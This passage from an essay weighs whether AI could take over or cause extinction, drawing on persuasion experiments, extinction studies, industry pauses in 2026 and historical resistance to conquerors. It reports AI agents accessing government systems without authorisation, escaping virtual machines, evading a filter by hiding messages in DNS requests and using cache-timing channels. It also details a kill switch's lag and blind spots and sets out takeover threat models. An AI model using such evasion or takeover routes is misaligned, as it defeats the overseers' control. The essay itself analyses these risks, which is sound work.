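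Lee answered the hiring objection in the same discussion. He imagined an AI system with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers trying to build enough weapons to overpower civilisation. It would need permits for its factories, and local officials would ask to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were building, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, the system would first have to build ports and airports, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make rifles, but not the heavy weapons that a global war also requires.

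This argument works well against a secret robot army but less well against hiring in general. A machine would not have to hide new data centres and power stations, because companies build these openly, and a human front could meet the officials. It would also not need to hire or persuade every worker. Another reader gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where people pack whatever the software assigns them. A hostile program running the warehouse could send goods anywhere without the packers knowing. Someone asked how this would lead from traffic jams and toy drones to taking over the world, and did not get a very convincing answer.

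Lee also argued in 2014 that a computer would be no better than a human scientist at recruiting the thousands of helpers that a takeover would need. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give some reason to doubt this. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted about something neutral.

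| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching tool let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them. No individual human estimate was higher than the AI average.

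The AI system's advantage over the coached debaters seems to have come from the volume of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the system to human speed and length, its lead disappeared. Persuasiveness depended on the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

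In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from professional canvassers.

Changing one's mind about a policy or giving away a few pence is still very different from helping a machine take power. AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. A machine that needed a repair crew for ten years could not rely on one conversation, but it could talk to the crew every day or pay them.

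The experiments also took place entirely in text, between strangers. A commenter on Lee's other essay had argued that people listen most to those they trust, and that talking in person works better than a phone call, which works better than text. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, and canvassers who usually meet donors in person may do better on a doorstep. But AI outperformed people in text, where it can hold thousands of conversations at once, and a machine looking for helpers would need only a few of those thousands to agree.

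### Extinction and control

RAND's May 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* addresses dependence more directly. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change, setting aside whether it would want to. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American.

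The team found that people would be hard to wipe out. It thought that even using all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of diseases, or the mass production of very powerful greenhouse gases, might in principle kill everyone, but the team found that either would be immensely difficult. The Sociable, a technology news site, quotes the study's conclusion that extinction would not be plausible in any of the three scenarios unless somebody intended it.

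According to Vermeer, an AI system would need four things to succeed:

1. It would have to adopt human extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to be able to carry on without people.

The fourth requirement applies whether or not the machine is trying to survive. Some of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were willing to end their own runs, so a machine might accept its own destruction to reach its goal. But Vermeer argues that killing everyone would require further action after society began to collapse, which a machine without electricity could not take. The greenhouse gases might be an exception, because they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and would keep heating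 the planet after the machine had stopped.

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI system that meets all four requirements, perhaps by accident. But machines' dependence on people is a substantial barrier to human extinction for as long as it lasts.

Machines' dependence on people is a much weaker barrier to control than to extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, made this objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The group calculates that this was about 0.01% of the population. That figure makes conquest look too easy, since the German army had already invaded and other people had died in the fighting. But the occupation still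 supports the group's main point, because Germany ruled the country for the next five years while relying on Dutch farms, factories and officials.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also treats extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that need separate arguments. Anyone who claims that everyone would die has to explain why people scattered across the world could not survive or adapt. People could lose power permanently while remaining alive and even prosperous.

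The abilities a machine would need are also different. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A machine could do all of these things while people still drove its fuel trucks and replaced its servers.

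Dependence does give those people something to withhold. A machine ruler that needs electricians might pay them well or, like Thompson's slave-owner, force them to work. Electricians who stopped work to weaken the ruler would often cut off power to homes and hospitals too, and would lose their wages while the machine looked for replacements.

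## Whether people would refuse, restrict or switch off the machines

People would have many easier chances to prevent a takeover before electricians had to strike against a machine ruler. They could decide not to build a dangerous machine, keep it away from the internet and from weapons, or switch it off at the first sign of trouble. Sceptics argue that a takeover requires people to miss every one of these chances, so a single good decision could prevent it.

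### Precautions and checkpoints

In *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover*, Whitby and Oliver treat the problem as "theoretical crime prevention", denying machines the motive, means and opportunity for a takeover. Their precautions include failsafe mechanisms, ethical programming and "buddy systems", in which one agent presumably watches another, but they give most weight to keeping the final say with humans. They see no reason why people would not adopt these measures, because they think most of those in power, and to a lesser extent the public, have "the right stuff".

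They did not think the precautions would be infallible, so they also worried about machines being everywhere. When they first presented the paper, somebody objected that technology was already everywhere and no takeover seemed near. Whitby agreed that most homes contain a surprising number of electric motors and that these are harmless, but motors cannot receive new software or send messages to each other. Machines that can do both might change their behaviour very quickly, and he thought people might have to limit their spread. *A metaphor* also advises against connecting machines to the world without good reason and confidence.

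Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a newer version of the argument from books and the press. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people would not notice such a machine and turn it off, though he later became more worried about AI. Put together, these arguments give people at least five checkpoints:

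1. They can decide not to build a superintelligence.
2. They can keep control of the resources it needs.
3. They can decide not to automate the whole economy.
4. They can deny it access to weapons of mass destruction.
5. They can shut it down if it becomes a threat.

Five checkpoints are much safer than one if they fail independently. If each has a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous machine, the chance that all five fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But one cause could weaken all of them. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that companies or countries race so intensely that each checkpoint works only 10% of the time. The chance that all five fail is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%, during the race, which raises the overall chance to about 13%.

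Swoboda and colleagues have little faith in the last four checkpoints, because people would reach them only after a superintelligence existed. It could earn money on financial markets, deceive people, break into military networks and store copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. Their argument about resources is too quick, since money buys electricity only as long as somebody delivers it. Their argument about the off switch is more convincing, because a machine that can plan would expect people to use it.

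They consider deciding not to build such a machine more promising, but this requires people to recognise the danger in advance and then cooperate. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and a company that expects to profit from it has a reason to play down the risk.

### Luddites, clones and reactors

People have tried to refuse technologies before, with mixed results. Governments have made significant efforts to steer nuclear power, cars and plastics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. Cars and plastics are now almost everywhere, so steering a technology is easier than refusing it.

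The Luddites are the most famous example of people refusing machines. From 1811, textile workers in Nottinghamshire broke stocking frames that employers were using to make cheap goods and cut wages. Workers in Yorkshire attacked machines for finishing woollen cloth, and those in Lancashire attacked power looms. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected districts, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The authorities hanged 17 men after trials at York in January 1813. Some Nottingham employers raised wages for a while, but the machines spread, and the Yorkshire cloth finishers lost their trade within a generation.

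People have so far refused to clone human babies. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and she was the only live lamb from 277 attempts. Within a few years many countries banned cloning babies, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned baby. The United States never passed a federal ban, so law cannot be the whole explanation. Cloning had obvious dangers for the child, few people wanted it, and no industry depended on it.

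In a related but less reassuring case, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A court sent him to prison for three years, but most people first heard of the experiment after the girls had been born.

Nuclear power shows that a country can refuse something valuable. Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and in 1978 its voters decided by 50.5% to 49.5% not to start it. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, after accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had helped to turn opinion against nuclear power. But France still gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors, and China is building more of them.

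| Technology | Visible harm | Profit given up by refusing | Rivals who carried on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machines | Lower wages, lost trades | Large for employers | Other mills | The machines spread |
| Human cloning | Deaths and deformities in cloned animals | Very little | No confirmed case | The refusal has held |
| Nuclear power | Major accidents | Large | France, China and others | Some countries refused |

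The harm the machines did was visible, but the Luddites failed because the people who profited from the machines had Parliament and the army on their side, and most of the workers could not vote. Austrian voters had the power to refuse and used it, at considerable cost. Of the three cases here, the only refusal that held worldwide was also the cheapest, though three cases cannot establish a general rule.

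AI resembles the textile machines in the profit at stake and the number of rivals. Austria could do without its nuclear reactor whatever France did, but with AI, if one country refused to build a dangerous machine and another built it, both could lose control.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit where Uuk works, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months, but no leading company did. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that if companies would not pause while the profits were still limited, there was no good reason to expect them to behave responsibly when the stakes were highest.

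Since then, two of the leading companies have paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped part of its training and moved resources to safety after the intrusion at Hugging Face, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September it paused for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Anthropic announced a delay on 30 November.

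| Date | What the company held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| 25 September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Until 1 October | The release of another model four days into the pause |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI: the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
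| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller research runs and sales of existing models |

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is perhaps the best example of a checkpoint that worked. The company dropped the planned launch after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted more time to meet its own safety criteria. It released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to customers seven weeks after the news of the shelving. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, which is what a checkpoint should achieve, but outsiders have to rely largely on the company's word.

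The September pause in training did not stop OpenAI from releasing a new model. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) points out that this model had a "critical" cybersecurity rating. The pause did change how OpenAI works. When training restarted on 1 October, the models no longer had access to the internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can use instead of live sites. OpenAI adopted this restriction after two incidents, 26 years after *A metaphor* advised it.

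Anthropic moved its pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, and sets out what a law should require. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and that more than 100 other employees are to follow. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that such reassignments make the postponement more than a delay.

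Some of the pressure comes from employees and the public. *Pacing the Frontier* is also the title of an open letter that Amodei linked to in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Exame reported that by late November, employees of both were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. Anthropic replied that keeping a system inside a company does not remove the risk. OpenAI, for instance, had no plans to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

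Texas also had a data-centre pause in 2026. Opponents of data centres usually complain about electricity prices, water and noise, not about a takeover, but blocking a data centre still prevents machines from running there.

### What competition does to a pause

Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a company is three months ahead and its rivals keep working, it loses half its lead by pausing for six weeks and all of it by pausing for three months. A company that wants to stay ahead can therefore pause only briefly.

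These delays are much shorter than the time Amodei thinks the problem needs. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Even one year is nearly nine times as long as a six-week delay. He expects to gain that much time only if companies, and eventually governments, slow down together.

He calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and says that Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. In February 2026 the company rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reports that it would no longer pause without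 a significant lead over its competitors. The November delay shows that it will sometimes pause anyway, but its commitment to do so is weakest when competitors are close.

Rivals also increase the number of decisions that have to go right. If ten developers could build a dangerous machine, and each independently has a 95% chance of refraining, the chance that all ten refrain is about 60%. The series of checkpoints that protects people from one machine has to work again for every developer's machine.

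Amodei hopes competition can also improve safety. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which leads others to race. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth a faster race. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, so they disagree mainly about which effect is larger, and neither gives figures that could settle it.

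Some critics doubt that Anthropic gave up much. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blogger objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, but it is hard to argue that the delay hurt the share price.

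The delay itself was probably real. The same blogger points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have much the same access as employees. They could check some of what the blogger says nobody can check, although under Amodei's plan they would only verify and report, and could not give orders.

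OpenAI has the same difficulty with its rivals. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company saying that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with the limits rising as safety methods improve. According to UA.News, it does not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limits.

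Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block the training or use of a model that passed certain thresholds of capability without matching improvements in safety. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic, his company, has started with 14 days, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents the company's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

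In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. Such a rule could still prevent an accident, so Anthropic's motive matters less than whether the rule would apply to Anthropic too.

The American president has shown no wish to impose such a law. Donald Trump has vowed never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, Associated Press, September 2026), and a few days earlier he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". The accord he and six technology companies signed that month is voluntary. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for restrictions, so the policy could change. For now, the companies say they cannot slow down enough alone, and the government has declined to make them all do so.

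### How quickly people notice

Schmidt assumed that people would notice a dangerous machine in time, and the incidents of 2026 allow a rough test of that assumption. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened files on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government on 10 September.

That was 84 days after the event. At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, and the government waited another 10 to 40. Le Recul reports that OpenAI's models reached four Australian government systems. The company has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

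Detection seems to have become faster. Nine days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's finding that its agents were probably responsible. On 20 September a model in training got round a filter and contacted an outside chatbot by hiding messages in DNS requests, the look-ups that computers use to find websites. This time a second model, which was monitoring the first, flagged the activity. Three incidents are weak evidence of a trend, especially because people can count only the ones they have discovered.

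The Medicare delay did not give the agent control of anything. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in July could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If such a group went unnoticed for 84 days, people might lose the chance to stop it easily. Amodei runs a company that competes with OpenAI and offers no calculation for his estimate, so the estimate is best treated as an informed worry.

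People also need to recognise dangerous abilities before a model has used them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers agree on a ceiling for their models until they can monitor them better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains how he would help to measure progress. The measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which is lower for better models:

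log perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i),

where N is the number of pieces of text and p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural ones, as in this formula, GPT-4 gave the correct next piece a typical probability of about 40%.

Pachocki expects that new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50%, but he does not know what they would be. This supports Swoboda and colleagues' doubts about recognising danger, since a developer could know that a model had become better at prediction without knowing what else it could now do.

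The measure would also be hard to turn into a common rule. Each laboratory tests its models on different data, so the same score can mean different things. Training after pretraining can also make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures, which would be more informative but give companies more to argue about.

### Whether the off switch would work

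Even a company that notices a problem has to be able to stop it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed during the September incident. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping its research models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes how it works:

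1. Every research job receives its own identification number.
2. Before the model produces an answer, the software that runs it asks Control Room for permission.
3. If somebody has stopped the job, Control Room refuses the request. A monitoring model can also order a stop.
4. If Control Room itself breaks down, the software blocks all requests until it works again.

The last step is the most important because it means that cutting the connection stops the model. Many other off switches need a working connection to send the order to stop, so an attacker can defeat them by cutting it. OpenAI had applied this rule to its most advanced research first and planned to extend it to the rest within days.

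A job can continue for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop, because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If a thousand agents each produced 100 words a second, they could write 3.5 million words in that time. OpenAI wants to remove the delay, but it took the company at least 44 days to learn of the Medicare incident, so detecting problems sooner would help far more than stopping jobs faster.

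Control Room also works only on computers that OpenAI controls. The company looks for models running outside the system, but it can search only its own machines thoroughly. OpenAI's test agents found ways to escape from virtual machines, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them. Some also communicated by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and added checks, according to Engadget. On 23 October METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system.

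A model would be much harder to stop if it were copied outside its developer's computers. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are a large file, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it. This is why Anthropic spent part of its delay on protecting weights from theft. Companies such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights, so they cannot shut down the copies that other people run.

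People still have some protection because AI models need suitable computers. The largest models run on groups of expensive chips, mostly in data centres, which have owners, addresses and electricity bills. An escaped copy of one could not run on a household laptop. However, it might rent or hijack computers in several countries, and the authorities in each would have to find it and agree to act. Smaller models need much less computing power, and some can run on ordinary computers.

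Reliance creates a different problem, because a system can be easy to switch off but very hard to do without. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the world's total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. If hospitals, banks and power companies depended on the same AI system, switching it off could do similar damage. An operator who was only 20% sure the system was dangerous would find that decision very hard. Warwick had made much the same point about automated defences in wartime.

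In a 2025 assessment, RAND considered what governments could do about a rogue AI system that had spread around the world. The options included shutting down the internet, disabling electronics over large areas and using other AI systems to hunt the rogue one. None looked dependable, because they would be hard to carry out worldwide and might not reach every copy. They could also do enormous harm to the people they were meant to protect.

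Preparation could make some of these decisions easier. A hospital that practises working on paper can manage without its AI system for a week, and a power company that keeps trained staff in its control rooms can run the grid without one. But the staff and the practice cost money every year, and a competitor that did without them would be cheaper to run until it had to switch its AI system off.

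## What the history of resistance to conquerors and rulers shows

If people missed every chance to prevent a takeover, they could still resist it afterwards. Conquerors and dictators have often lost to people with worse weapons. North Vietnam outlasted the United States, Afghan fighters outlasted the Soviet Union, and mostly unarmed crowds helped to bring down communist governments across Eastern Europe in 1989. Sceptics expect machine rulers to run into similar trouble, but whether they would depends on why the human ones lost.

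### Occupation, endurance and obedience

Holding a country takes far more people than defeating its army. A common planning rule, based on work in the 1990s by James Quinlivan of RAND, is to have about 20 soldiers and police officers per 1,000 inhabitants where unrest is serious. By that rule, a country of 50 million would need a million. The occupier has to pay and feed this force for as long as the unrest lasts, while the rebels live at home and choose when to fight. The rebels can succeed without winning battles if the occupier gives up first.

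Rulers also need the people they rule. Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, built a theory of resistance on this dependence. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people who cooperate, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and sanctions. All six come from society, which can withhold them. A ruler can punish people for disobeying, but soldiers and police officers have to carry out the punishment, and they can refuse too.

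In March 1920, several thousand right-wing German troops seized Berlin and made a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers went on strike and cut off the city's trains, water and electricity. Many officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow had tanks in the streets, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

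Sharp thought disobedience works only when it is widespread and continues under repression, and when people have organisations that the ruler does not control, such as unions, churches or town councils. How much pressure they can apply also depends on how badly the ruler needs what they withhold.

Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objects that most societies do not divide neatly into rulers and subjects. Workers differ in pay, status and ethnic background, and many of them benefit from the system that exploits them. If they strike, their employer can often replace them. Martin adds that resistance depends on technology, because a community that can feed and shelter itself can hold out better than one that relies on outside supplies. Both points would matter more under machine rulers, which might replace strikers with software and control the networks that deliver food and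 power.

### Wars between strong and weak sides

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) tried to measure how often the weaker side won wars between 1800 and 1998 that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere, and kept the war in his sample if that side was still at least five times as powerful. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. By this measure the United States was about 50 times as powerful, even after halving.

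The weaker side won nearly 30% of the wars, and its share of victories rose over time. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013) reproduces the figures from Arreguín-Toft's later book, which covers slightly more wars.

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
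| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

Andrew Mack's earlier explanation was that the stronger side has less at stake. Its survival does not depend on the war, so the public or rival politicians eventually force it to give up. Arreguín-Toft thinks this happens mainly in long wars, and that how long a war lasts depends on the two sides' strategies. A side using a direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while a side using an indirect one tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side through "barbarism", mainly attacks on civilians.

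When both sides used the same type of strategy, the stronger side won 76% of the wars. When one side used a direct strategy and the other an indirect one, the weaker side won 63% of the wars. These wars also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7.

This explains only a minority of the weaker side's victories. The shares in the article imply that the two sides used different types of strategy in about 22 of 170 wars, and that the weaker side won about 14 of those. It also won about 35 of the other 148, where the theory predicts that it will lose.

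Arreguín-Toft's count of victories also favours the weak, because he treated stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. It is also hard to decide when a war is over. The Belfer Center's *How the Weak Win Wars*, a summary of the book, reports that the United States won in Afghanistan within a few months in 2002. But the war still had "no end in sight" when Richardson wrote his *Book Review* (2011) for Small Wars Journal, and the Taliban returned to power in 2021. Arreguín-Toft acknowledges that records of many colonial and civil wars omit the size of the forces or their strategies, and that his data can show only a correlation.

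Even with these generous rules, the stronger side won about 70% of the wars. The sample supports the claim that much stronger powers often lose, but the weaker side's odds would not reassure people facing a machine army.

### Campaigns against governments

Most people who resist a government do not have an army. The political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth spent two years collecting data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government or free a territory. They compared armed campaigns with ones that relied mainly on protests, strikes and other nonviolent methods. Chenoweth began the research suspecting that only violence had achieved major change, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019).

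*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) reported that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns it studied succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Researchers in this field usually count a campaign as successful if it brings down the government or wins independence within a year of its peak.

The explanation is close to Sharp's. Nonviolent campaigns attract more people and a wider range of people, which gives them more ways to persuade a government's supporters to change sides. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. White business owners in South Africa began to support the movement against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions made the system expensive for them.

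*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extends the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Of those that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded. But success has become much rarer since 2010, with fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones succeeding.

One possible reason is that governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements themselves. The average nonviolent campaign of the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, and the average since 2010 has been 1.3%. Recent movements have also relied heavily on demonstrations and neglected general strikes, which deprive a ruler of far more because they stop services such as trains.

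Organisers may choose nonviolence where they already have a good chance of winning, which would make it look more effective in these figures than it is. Chenoweth replies that the difference remains after allowing for the type of government, its military capacity and its use of repression. Small movements that collapsed before anyone noticed them are probably missing from the data, which would raise the success rates. A victory within a year also may not last. Protesters in Sudan brought down Omar al-Bashir in April 2019, but the army seized power in 2021 and a civil war began in 2023.

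### Haiti and Mexico

Averages don't show how a particular side wins. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people defeated armies from three European powers. In Mexico, a few hundred Spaniards brought down an empire of several million people. Disease and divisions among their enemies helped the winners in both cases.

| | Saint-Domingue, 1791–1804 | Mexico, 1519–1521 |
|---|---|---|
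| Balance at the start | Nearly 500,000 enslaved people, 30,000 to 40,000 white colonists | About 500 Spaniards, several million people under Aztec rule |
| First success | Rebels burn hundreds of plantations | Hernán Cortés takes the emperor hostage |
| Divisions among the enemy | France, Spain and Britain fight over the colony | Cities that resent Aztec rule join the Spaniards |
| Worst moment | French troops capture the leader, Toussaint Louverture | The Aztecs drive the Spaniards out of the capital |
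| Disease | Yellow fever kills European soldiers | Smallpox kills people on all sides |
| Outcome | Independence | Three centuries of Spanish rule |

The revolt in Saint-Domingue began in August 1791. Two years later, with Spain and Britain attacking the colony, French officials freed the enslaved people there to gain their support. Louverture, who had been fighting for Spain, changed sides in 1794 and helped France keep the colony. Britain lost more than 10,000 soldiers, most to disease, before it left in 1798.

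Napoleon sent about 20,000 troops in 1802 to take back control, and many more later. Several of Louverture's generals joined the French, who captured him by deception and shipped him to France, where he died in prison. Then news arrived that France had restored slavery in Guadeloupe, and the generals changed sides again. Yellow fever was killing the French army, and a new war with Britain cut off its supplies. The last French troops surrendered in November 1803.

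Cortés was a rebel whose expedition defied the governor of Cuba. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* summarises his campaign. He landed in April 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and gained allies on his way to Tenochtitlan, a city of over 200,000 people. He ruled it for several months through the captive emperor. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own arrived to arrest him, he left part of his army in the city, defeated the newcomers and recruited the survivors.

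The people of Tenochtitlan rose against the Spaniards in 1520, and Cortés fought his way out at night with heavy losses. He took refuge in Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and built a larger alliance while smallpox spread. For the final attack in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors, so about 99% of his army was indigenous. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

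### The conquistadors as a precedent

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, wrote that summary to make a point about machines. He also cites Francisco Pizarro, who arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with about a thousand men. Kokotajlo argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a huge territory even if it starts with little knowledge, has only moderately better technology and has members who quarrel with each other. He thinks the conquistadors' other advantage was the skill in strategy and diplomacy they had gained from earlier conquests.

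In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo responds to a simple model of military takeover in which a machine would need more power than the rest of the world combined. He thinks it might be enough for a machine to advise one group of people in a war against another and end up in charge of the winners.

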